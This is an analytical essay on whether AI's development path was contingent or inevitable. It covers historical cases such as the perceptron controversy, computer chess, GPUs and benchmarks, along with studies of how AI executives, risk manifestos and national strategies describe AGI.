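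The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, a doctoral student of MacKenzie's, interviewed about 40 people involved in this history, including Minsky and Papert. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) argued that the usual explanation gets the order of events wrong. Minsky and Papert's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and two of the three main neural network groups had turned to other work before the book came out. Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block objected in a 1970 review that the abilities of more complex perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored", but few people listened. By then the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was funding symbolic AI at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and the researchers there had the best access to digital computers.

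After neural networks lost support, their absence became an argument against them. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. In a 1996 article on the controversy over Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, Olazaran concluded that people came to see the book as decisive because symbolic AI had become established and its proponents needed to justify its position.

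The participants later retold the story to suit their circumstances. In 1981, when neural networks were still out of favor, Minsky said the book had been "too good" and had left nothing for students to do. Papert (1988), writing after the revival, complained that the standard history had cast him in a "romantic story" and insisted that more than half of the book was favorable to perceptrons. Symbolic AI grew throughout the 1970s, and some researchers, especially in Europe, kept working on neural networks, but an essay on Triple Ampersand (2020) still repeats the common view that the book led to a decade and a half without AI research.

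The method that brought neural networks back is called backpropagation. Take the smallest possible case, in which an input x passes through one middle unit, h = w₁x, to an output y = w₂h. If the output should have been T, define the error as E = ½(y − T)². The chain rule from calculus then gives

dE/dw₂ = (y − T)h

dE/dw₁ = (y − T)w₂x

The second formula carries the output's error back through w₂ to calculate how much w₁ contributed to it. A training program can then change both weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. The method needs units whose output changes smoothly, whereas a perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1.

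David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986, but Paul Werbos had worked out something very similar as a Harvard student in the early 1970s. Werbos told Olazaran that he had taken it to Minsky as a way around the problems raised in *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky was not impressed. His thesis committee did not think training neural networks was enough for a doctorate, so he applied the method to a political science problem instead. Werbos had a claim to priority to defend and was recalling conversations from almost 20 years earlier, but Minsky remembered him too and confirmed having thought the idea impractical.

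Papert and Minsky disagreed about whether neural networks could have returned earlier. Papert said that the famous demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, because backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions. Both wanted to show that the revival had not refuted them, so neither is an impartial witness. If Papert was right, sponsors and thesis committees set the field back more than ten years.

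Olazaran goes further and, like Pinch and Bijker with the bicycle, refuses to explain the winning approach's success by its technical superiority. His evidence doesn't fully support this. Rosenblatt and others tried for years to train networks with several layers and failed, which was a good reason for a sponsor to fund other work. The case shows that the timing was contingent. It is weaker evidence that the route was, because neural networks lost nearly all their support and came back anyway, much as the share of red balls recovers after a disturbance in a process with one stable outcome. The comparison isn't exact, because computers had also improved in the meantime.

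### Chess as a test problem

Researchers can also influence a field through the problems they choose. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use for experiments. Ensmenger (2011) used technical papers, tournament history and histories of genetics to examine how the choice of chess affected AI research in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*

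In 1950, Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to play chess. It could examine every line of play to a certain depth, or it could consider only the promising ones, as a strong human player does. He preferred the selective approach but worked out the exhaustive one in detail, using a procedure called minimax. Suppose White has two possible moves. If White plays the first, Black's replies lead to positions that the program scores at +3 or −2 for White. If White plays the second, they lead to positions scored at +1 or 0. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −2 and the second 0, and the program plays the second.

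No computer can follow every line of play to the end of a chess game. With 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns, there are 38⁸⁴ lines, a number with 133 digits. Programs therefore stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. Minimax, which chooses the best move assuming the opponent will also play their best, was easy to program, tolerated errors, and played better on faster computers. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach, which examined only the most promising moves.

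Chess had advantages as a research problem that had little to do with thinking. It already had a notation that computers could read, a rating system and a tournament circuit. Many programmers played it, the public regarded it as a mark of genius, and matches between American and Soviet programs made a good Cold War spectacle. Unlike researchers working on language, chess researchers could show sponsors a rating that rose year after year.

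In 1958, Simon and his colleagues predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon thought that a successful chess machine would reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. It examined 200 million positions per second, whereas studies had found that human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead. John McCarthy compared the result to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies: "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

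Ensmenger suggests that AI might have developed quite differently if researchers had chosen Go rather than chess, since Go has too many possible moves for simple minimax to work well. When he wrote, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs. A few years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, a victory that the Computer History Museum presents as an illustration of the rise of neural networks. Go did favor a different method, but neural networks had already become dominant in image recognition by then. A laboratory that took up Go in 1965 would have lacked the computers to train them, and its programs might have lost to amateurs for thirty years before its funding ended.

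The chess case is good evidence that computer chess could have taken a different route. It is harder to say how much the choice held back AI as a whole, because symbolic researchers were also building expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists, and these had considerable success in industry. The case also counts against inferring from steady progress where a technology is heading. Chess programs improved for four decades and reached the goal that researchers had set, but their ability did not extend beyond chess.

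### The hardware lottery

AI researchers depend on machines that other people design for other purposes. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker, then a researcher at Google, drew on published papers and the history of computing, with neural networks as her main example.

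She dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963, and convolutional networks, a design suited to images, to 1982. A researcher combined the two in 1989. Most of the necessary mathematics was in place by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks did not become widely accepted until the 2010s. Ordinary processors were poorly suited to them. Training a network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, means calculating a million entries, and each entry requires 1,000 multiplications. No entry depends on another, so a machine with enough simple calculators could work on all of them at once. An ordinary processor handles instructions largely one after another and has to keep fetching numbers from memory through a narrow channel.

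Researchers had asked for parallel hardware since the early 1980s. Companies and laboratories built some, but much of it suited the logic programs of symbolic AI, and the chips for neural networks had no consumer market to fund improvements. Ordinary processors were also gaining speed so quickly that a specialized chip could be obsolete soon after it was finished.

In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which were developed for video games. GPUs do the same simple calculation for many points on a screen at once, which is very close to what a neural network needs. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

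Neural networks were delayed twice, so Hooker, who blames hardware, and Olazaran, who blames a lost controversy, do not necessarily disagree. If Papert was right about the demonstrations of the 1980s, hardware was not the main obstacle before 1986. It was a serious obstacle afterward, when researchers had backpropagation and wanted to train much deeper networks.

The GPU case shows that timing can depend on an accident. If fewer people had wanted realistic video games, the hardware that neural networks needed might well have arrived later. It probably would have arrived eventually, because scientists and engineers have many other uses for parallel calculation.

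Hooker makes a stronger claim about future research. Chip companies now design processors specifically for the matrix multiplication that neural networks use, so an idea that needs a different kind of computation starts at a disadvantage. Her example is capsule networks, which were designed to fix some weaknesses in how convolutional networks recognize objects. Two Google researchers found in 2019 that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialized ones. Developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years, which few people would spend on an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that companies may keep improving transformers for language because chips suit them, and neglect text diffusion, which might be better in the long run.

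Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and nobody has shown that capsule networks would have. Chip companies also have good reasons to build for methods that already work. In 2020 she thought the returns from larger networks were diminishing, and she compared making networks larger to building "a ladder to the moon". Companies have since got far more out of large networks than that comparison suggested.

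### Benchmarks and the narrowing of research

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a modern benchmark has four parts: a problem, a shared dataset with some examples held back for testing, a scoring method, and a public ranking. DARPA, formerly ARPA, had the money and authority to make such contests normal in AI research, which helped move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recounts that researchers needed better tests, so David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download.

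The most influential contest used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and ran from 2010 to 2017. A neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate in 2012, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the era of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was a lot of stigma around the method until striking results on a test everybody understood changed people's minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it.

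Wilson's estimate is one expert's guess, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. It is the opposite of what happened to Rosenblatt's group. Skeptics could look at a score in 2012, while in 1970 Block could only tell skeptics that larger perceptrons were promising.

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarking then helped produce a monoculture. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarizes their account. Several families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded rapidly after the boom in deep learning around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that reward one or a few qualities, such as accuracy, because making a deep learning model larger reliably raises its accuracy. If scientists must set a record to publish in the best places, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven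 methods, not innovating new ones".

A made-up example shows how this can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose an established method scores 90% and improves by one point a year, while a new method scores 80% and would improve by three points a year if people worked on it. The new method would catch up after five years. But doctoral students who need a record score every year can't wait that long, so nobody works on it and it stays at 80%.

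Record benchmark scores can also be partly luck. A score of 90% on a test of 1,000 images has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence that one model is better than another. *Position* (2026), a critique of the field's reliance on benchmarks, cites research on a "benchmark lottery", in which the choice of test often matters more than the method's properties.

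It is difficult to say how far AI research has narrowed. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020) characterizes research fields by their typical vocabulary. Of the 50 terms it lists for machine learning, 16 contain "neural network" or an abbreviation of it. This suggests that neural networks had become prominent, but many of the 16 are singular and plural forms of the same name, and a single list cannot show a change over time.

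The result also depends on whether one measures shares or quantities. A field might publish 1,000 papers a year, divided equally among four methods, and later publish 10,000, with 85% using one method and 5% using each of the others. One common measure of diversity squares each share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. By that measure, the effective number of methods falls from 4 to about 1.4, yet each of the minor methods now has 500 papers a year instead of 250. Such narrowing would make a change of direction less likely but still possible, because some researchers would still know how to use the other methods.

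Benchmarks helped overturn one orthodoxy and then helped establish another, so they don't always protect popular methods. They favor methods that score well now over ones that might do so later. This is evidence that both the timing and the route of AI development depend on how researchers judge one another's work. Koch and Peterson's account would be stronger evidence about the route if one of the methods that faded had since matched deep learning once funded.

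### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning, reads the same history very differently. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. During a single project, a researcher's computing power stays roughly constant, so building in human knowledge can work best. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows so much that methods that can use it will overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

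*Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on the essay, lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as Sutton's cases. Chess is the most useful to compare, because Ensmenger uses it too. Ensmenger argues that researchers let tournament results distract them from studying thought, while Sutton argues that they wanted computers to play as people do and were disappointed when a simpler method worked better.

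Sutton has a good reply to the claim that researchers simply promoted the methods they liked. If methods that experts disliked kept winning, the experts' tastes can't be the whole explanation. Matuschak notes that people find it satisfying to use their own understanding of a problem, and much less satisfying to let a computer work through it by brute force. Shannon preferred the selective approach to chess, and many researchers looked down on neural networks until 2012.

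Researchers judged AI methods by tournament results or benchmark scores. Minimax was the most effective way to win at chess, but a poor way to learn how people think. A study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference found "strong adherence" to the bitter lesson, according to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*. This finding fits both Sutton's view that general methods work best and Koch and Peterson's view that researchers do what scores well and gets published, so it does not show which view is right.

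The lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, and it generalizes from problems that researchers have already solved. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that computation combined with general methods keeps outperforming other approaches, but asks which problems this holds for and what people should do about the rest.

Sutton's argument is the best historical support for the inner-logic version of the inevitability claim. It implies that when computation is cheap, researchers will sooner or later favor methods that use a lot of it, whoever is in charge. They would still have many routes to choose from, because searching through chess moves and training a neural network are both general methods in Sutton's sense. The argument also doesn't establish that such methods lead to AGI.

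### Are rival laboratories independent trials?

Repeated discovery would be evidence that AI researchers were bound to find certain methods, and backpropagation is the usual example. Control engineers used similar mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s. Werbos developed his version in the early 1970s, Seppo Linnainmaa published one in 1976, and Rumelhart's group followed in 1986.

These discoveries may not have been independent. Werbos believed that his idea had spread by word of mouth, and recalled meeting a stranger at a party who had heard of it. He also said that an official who had rejected his proposal to apply the idea to neural networks later helped fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart firmly denied knowing anything about Werbos's work, and Olazaran left the matter open.

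Even if the discoveries of backpropagation were all independent, they mainly show that anyone who knew calculus and had a use for the idea could easily find it, not that people would act on it. Engineers had the mathematics for decades before it changed AI, and Werbos had the application for more than ten years.

Today several competing companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, have built capable systems from large neural networks. These companies share methods, chips and staff, so their results are far from independent, though someone who believes in a fixed path could regard each system as a separate experiment with the same result.

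Statisticians have a formula for how much n related measurements are worth when someone averages them. If r is the correlation between any two, they are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten laboratories with a correlation of 0.8 would count as about 1.2 independent trials, and a thousand would count as no more than 1.25. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and laboratories are not thermometers, but the formula shows why adding another company that does the same thing hardly strengthens the case.

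Similar success in rival laboratories still shows that the method does not depend on one company's secrets or one brilliant team, which supports the argument that others would carry on if a single company stopped. It is much weaker evidence about whether a different method would have worked, since few laboratories with comparable resources have tried one.

Earlier researchers were not much more independent. Newell recalled that through the early 1960s, everyone working on mechanical accounts of the mind knew about one another's work and attended the same conferences. Several of them devised alpha–beta pruning, a way to skip hopeless branches in a chess search, at about the same time. American and Soviet laboratories, which both took up computer chess during the Cold War, are a slightly better comparison. But both countries already admired the game, so their shared choice may reflect its prestige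 more than any logic in the technology.

### A history with one run

Paul Dourish, a professor of informatics, wrote in an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books that AI's achievements are "much more contingent" than they seem. He argued that if AI's future is not inevitable, people may be able to choose, control or prevent it. The historical cases support his claim about contingency better than his claim about control. Neural networks took off partly because gamers bought graphics chips, a contingent result that nobody chose or could easily have planned. The decisions of ARPA and of the people who ran benchmarks are better examples of what an institution could deliberately do differently.

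The cases also share a weakness, which is that historians can't observe what would have happened if the decisions had gone the other way. They can find when a sponsor said no or a committee was unimpressed, and show that someone had reasonable grounds to decide otherwise. But with Minsky's support in 1972, Werbos might have revived neural networks, or he might have spent ten years on computers that were too slow and convinced everyone that Minsky was right. Wilson and Papert, who both took part in this history, can offer informed guesses about such alternatives, but nobody can check them.

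Few studies compare isolated research communities or examine sudden changes in funding, though such work could help settle these questions. Olazaran complained in 1991 that hardly anyone had studied the history of neural networks, and Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, still find that histories of machine learning offer the field less than they could. Better histories could narrow the plausible answers about the route and timing of AI development. They would be much less useful for determining whether it is bound for general intelligence, because the choices they can study were between methods, or between sooner and later. A path that would never reach general intelligence would also look the same so far as one that had not yet reached it.

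## Studies of how AI companies and risk writers describe the future

Histories of AI research mostly explain why people chose one method over another, while other studies examine how people write about AI's future and how their texts make one outcome look inevitable. Many of these studies use the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, which the STS scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett 2026) quotes their definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about.

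Under this definition, an engineer's private hope is not an imaginary, because nobody else holds it. A popular film about friendly robots isn't one either, unless institutions start to plan and spend around the idea. A forecast of chip prices doesn't qualify because it contains no view of how people ought to live. Jasanoff and Kim's examples came from nuclear power, which the US government promoted through its Atoms for Peace program and South Korea made part of a plan for national development. The idea overlaps with that of a self-fulfilling expectation, but an imaginary also includes a view of what a good society is and who should lead the way to it.

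Researchers usually look for imaginaries through discourse analysis. They study what a text includes and leaves out, which words the writer chooses for disputed things, and whom the writer presents as responsible. "The factory closed" and "the owners closed the factory" can describe the same event, but only the second names who made the decision. One sentence that omits the decision-maker proves little, since writers often leave out people whom every reader can identify. An analyst needs a pattern throughout the text, and preferably a comparison with other texts.

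### Two essays from 2024

Barkett compares Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on September 23, 2024, with Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the following month. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and confident throughout. Amodei's is about ten times as long and more cautious in tone, but he imagines the end of most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both:

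- Self-exemption: the writer distances himself from prophets and then makes prophecies.
- Teleological naturalization: he presents AGI as the next stage of history, so that the decisions behind it disappear from view.
- Qualified acknowledgment: he admits a risk and then carries on as if someone had dealt with it.
- Implicit indispensability: he describes a future that depends on his company without presenting the company as a business.

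Amodei's opening is the clearest case of self-exemption. He explains that he has said little about AI's benefits because he wanted to focus on risks and avoid propaganda, grandiosity and the flavor of science fiction. He criticizes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then makes sweeping predictions of his own. Careful writers also hedge before a bold claim, so Barkett judges whether a hedge is real by whether it narrows the claim that follows or admits other possible outcomes. He thinks Amodei's does neither.

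The test is good, but Amodei does better on it than Barkett acknowledges. Later in the essay, Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett himself calls this a real attempt at analysis. Based on these limits, Amodei's main estimate is that AI will speed up biology about tenfold, although he remains open to far more.

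Barkett's first example of teleological naturalization is Altman's sentence that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett argues that a path exists before anyone decides to walk along it, so Altman seems to reveal a future that was already there. But people also talk about a path to peace without thinking that peace is certain, and Altman lists human will among the things the path requires. Barkett's better example is Altman's history of the field, "deep learning worked". Barkett wrongly calls this a passive construction, but is right that it leaves out the sponsors who said no, the thesis committees and the gamers who bought graphics chips.

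Barkett's example from Amodei is about politics. Amodei wrote that simple moral intuitions lead to democracy and the rule of law, that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI could get us there faster. This is teleology, since it gives history a direction and an end, but the end is democracy rather than AGI. Amodei also qualified the claim with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett's conclusion that both Altman and Amodei present AGI as historically inevitable therefore depends mainly on the evidence from Altman.

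Barkett's evidence for indispensability comes largely from what the essays omit. Neither writer mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Barkett also notes that "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company. These observations are fair, but an executive who repeatedly praised his company would very likely have faced the same charge.

Barkett mainly argues that the essays resemble each other because their authors are in the same position, as leaders of AI companies. Rival companies have reasons to tell different stories, so when their leaders write in similar ways, he infers that their position pushes them to do so. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressure may also contribute. Two essays written a few weeks apart by executives in the same industry provide little more evidence than one. A better test would include essays by people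 in other positions, such as the head of a cancer charity or a fusion company. If those people also disclaimed prophecy, admitted risks briefly and put their own work at the center of a better future, Barkett would have described how leaders write about ambitious projects in general.

### The investor reading

A simpler explanation is that the essays are signals to investors and regulators. An investor who believes that AGI is inevitable will ask only which company will build it first. Talk of curing diseases also makes strict regulation look heartless. Barkett thinks this reading is correct but incomplete because it takes the companies' interests for granted. In his view, an executive who writes such an essay helps create the role of steward of humanity's future, and the executive's company then has an interest in keeping that role.

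Disclosure rules might be a sufficient remedy if the essays are only public relations. If the essays create authority, Barkett wants public forums where companies must appear as businesses with their own interests and where people discuss the steps in AI's development as choices.

The two readings are hard to tell apart from the essays alone, because both predict an optimistic text. Share prices provide a rough check. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. If investors cared only about reaching AGI as soon as possible, a promise to delay should have lowered the price. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. The delay is short, and investors may have liked the idea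 of a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

Barkett studied how executives produce these visions, not how readers receive them. He acknowledges that his method cannot show whether anyone believed the essays, so he treats them as attempts to establish an imaginary. This seriously limits the study, because an imaginary is by definition collectively held. If most readers were indifferent, the essays did not close off any alternatives.

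### Optimists, pessimists and critics

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one manifesto from each of three camps in the debate about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it, published *The Problem* in 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalized people, set out its research philosophy in 2022. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text, along four dimensions.

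| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Human extinction or loss of control, unless people act | Growing abundance for everyone | Technology that serves marginalized communities |
| Social order and values | Safety comes first; those who build superintelligence gain power only briefly | Entrepreneurs drive progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share in research, and researchers pay them for it |
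| Science and technology | A source of great progress that may escape human control | A solution to every material problem | Always political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| Determinism and agency | Disaster is nearly certain without a global halt or strict limits | Free markets and technology are the only route to prosperity | AI will deepen inequality unless people redistribute power |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, the catastrophic one as much as the optimistic one. Each presents AI's future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy.

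The word "unless" weakens this conclusion. A doctor who warns that an infection will kill a patient unless he takes antibiotics does not think the death is inevitable. MIRI likewise argues that competition is driving companies toward superintelligence but that governments could still stop them. This is the incentive version of the inevitability claim, with an exception that gives MIRI a reason to publish a manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev also wrote that they were investigating how the three groups construct AI's future as inevitable. This wording partly assumes the answer, although they did ask whether each text leaves room for human agency.

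Their evidence better supports the narrower finding that all three writers reduce many possible policies to one. MIRI presents the choice as a global halt or extinction, and Andreessen presents it as free markets or stagnation. Both say little about intermediate options, such as limits on particular uses.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in laws. The US executive order of 2023, for example, applied to models above a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and they infer from this a belief that more computation steadily produces more capability and more danger. But a government can set such a threshold without holding that belief. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the ideas in manifestos would reach policymakers, and they suggest interviews to find out.

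### National strategies

In a 2022 paper, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied official AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, all four governments describe AI as inevitable and disruptive, place it in a long history of technological progress, and conclude that the state must lead. The governments differ on the political and economic future they want AI to serve. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions create lock-in, because governments want returns on their investments and have to keep their promises.

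The four governments' agreement is in one respect better evidence for a shared imaginary than Barkett's essays, since the governments have different political systems and can spend public money on what they describe. But they also read one another's plans and fear falling behind, so their judgments aren't independent. A government that calls AI inevitable may also mean only that factories and hospitals will use it, which doesn't require AGI.

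Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a 2023 study by Onur Bakiner of 302 papers that companies, campaigners and others submitted on the European Union's draft AI Act. Bakiner found that the contributors held conflicting views of what AI is and whether law can or should steer it, and that many disagreed with the lawmakers. This range of views is some evidence that official visions of AI had not stopped people from imagining alternatives.

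### Inside the AI safety community

Public texts reveal less about how people come to believe that AGI is coming than a study of their community can. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examine researchers who work to prevent disasters from advanced AI. An epistemic culture is a community's way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace three ideas that brought several groups together: effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good), existential risk and AI safety. They then describe four ways in which these ideas spread:

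- career advice and online forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- competitions with prizes

Someone might read a forum, take its career advice, enter a contest and then work with people who arrived the same way. Princeton CITP, the university center where Shazeda Ahmed presented the research, says that members of this community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations, and that their culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. This would help explain why people in different institutions make similar forecasts. It doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, since medicine also combines a moral aim with factual claims and spreads its ideas through papers and training.

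The community's separation from universities is a better reason for caution. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's burdens but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. If these researchers mostly read and fund one another, their agreement may reflect a few influential arguments they have all heard.

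*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews held from March 2023 to February 2024. The interviewer asked participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, though an interview can't remove the influence of everything a person has already read. One question asked them to imagine a world that had avoided catastrophe and explain what people did to prevent it. That question makes sense only to someone who thinks people can affect the outcome, which counts against the picture of a fatalistic community.

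Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant papers from the 233 entries they found. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They found bold claims with little support, many comparisons that treat machines as human rivals, and few discussions of infrastructure, companies or politics. One paper, for instance, divides the short term from the long term at the moment when AI acquires self-consciousness, although its author grants that people dispute whether this can happen.

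These are real weaknesses in the 81 papers. But Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They left those out because they wanted peer-reviewed work, so they may have missed the arguments that most influence AI researchers. Those arguments could be better or worse than the ones they read.

### Ideological roots

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace talk of AGI and existential risk to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Bareis and colleagues list them:

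- transhumanism, which wants to improve human beings through technology
- extropianism, an early and especially optimistic branch of it
- singularitarianism, which expects the technological singularity
- cosmism, which looks forward to the spread of intelligence through space
- rationalism, here a mostly online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future

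In Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (2023), a participant who took up the subject in 2011 confirms part of this account. He recalls a discussion among science fiction fans, transhumanists and "mostly sober algorithms researchers". But he complains that critics either don't know the best arguments for taking advanced AI seriously or don't separate them from the "half-baked science fiction ideology" that accompanies them. He also concedes that recent advances prove little about whether researchers can reach the field's larger goals.

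His complaint is fair. An argument can come from an odd group of people and still be correct, and worry about powerful machines predates effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. The seven labels also group opponents together. MIRI, for example, wants to stop the machines that singularitarians look forward to. Bareis and colleagues have the same problem when they credit Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the center of US policy, although his manifesto attacks people who worry about it.

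Amodei has made a similar criticism of people more pessimistic than he is, warning in January 2026 against "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that "quasi-religious" was an ad hominem attack that lowered people's status without answering them. In the same passage, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". This is compatible with thinking that powerful AI is inevitable, since AI could arrive without causing doom. But if believing in doom can help cause it, then believing in AGI's arrival can help cause that too, as Fisher and Severini argue.

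### The argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, focuses on the effects of talk about AGI more than on its origins. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and large that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are not organized to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so.

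A made-up calculation shows how this reasoning works. Suppose a government can spend $100 billion either on power lines that will bring $500 billion in benefits or on AI that has a small chance of producing AGI worth $100 trillion. AI has the higher expected benefit if that chance is above 0.5%. Nobody can measure the chance precisely, so a supporter of the AI spending can always suggest 1% and, if that isn't enough, raise the $100 trillion. The reasoning is faulty because nobody can check these numbers, but the same arithmetic is sound when the numbers have some basis, as when a country pays for flood defenses against a rare storm.

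AI Now also argues that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists. It says people who warn of extinction worsen this by making AI look all-powerful and feeding fears of a race with China.

Amodei answers in his September 2026 essay that Anthropic has studied and publicized these risks and asked for regulation, even when critics accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. Belief in superintelligence has also led some politicians to demand much stricter laws. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. This counts against the claim that talk of AGI ends debate. AI Now could reply that the debate has narrowed to whether to speed AI up or slow it down, as it had already complained, and that the harm AI already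 does to people gets less attention as a result.

AI Now also points out that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing, and so serves the companies that make it. But a claim can be useful to the person making it and still be true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. If AGI is coming, companies will say so with a probability of 95%, and if it isn't, they will say so anyway with a probability of 90%. After hearing them say it, she should put the chance at

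0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 31%

The companies' announcement provides almost no evidence, but it gives her no reason to go below 30%. The same is true of claims by critics whose funding or reputation depends on distrust of the industry.

Similar rhetoric has preceded both a technology that worked and one that failed. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that physicists might soon make a new type of extremely powerful bomb. The letter hinted at German interest and asked for government support for physicists, including those behind the letter. An analyst would find urgency, a foreign rival and indispensable experts in it, and the bomb was possible. In the 1980s, according to AI Now, similar promises of military power and fears of Japan led the US government to spend a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed even by its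 own standards. Nobody could have told the two cases apart from the rhetoric alone, though physicists could have done so by studying uranium.

### Amodei in 2026

Barkett expected the four moves to persist because they come from the companies' position. Amodei's later essays allow a rough test of this, and the one from January 2026 fits well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his statement that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and he compared a civilization that survives it to someone who has reached adulthood. The comparison makes the arrival of powerful AI look like a stage of growth, which nobody chooses to go through.

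In September he wrote differently. AI is still the subject of some sentences, as when he says it "has been advancing drastically faster". But when he writes that "we must slow the pace", the people who build AI are the ones who act. He also says that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", acknowledging that people might choose not to pursue it.

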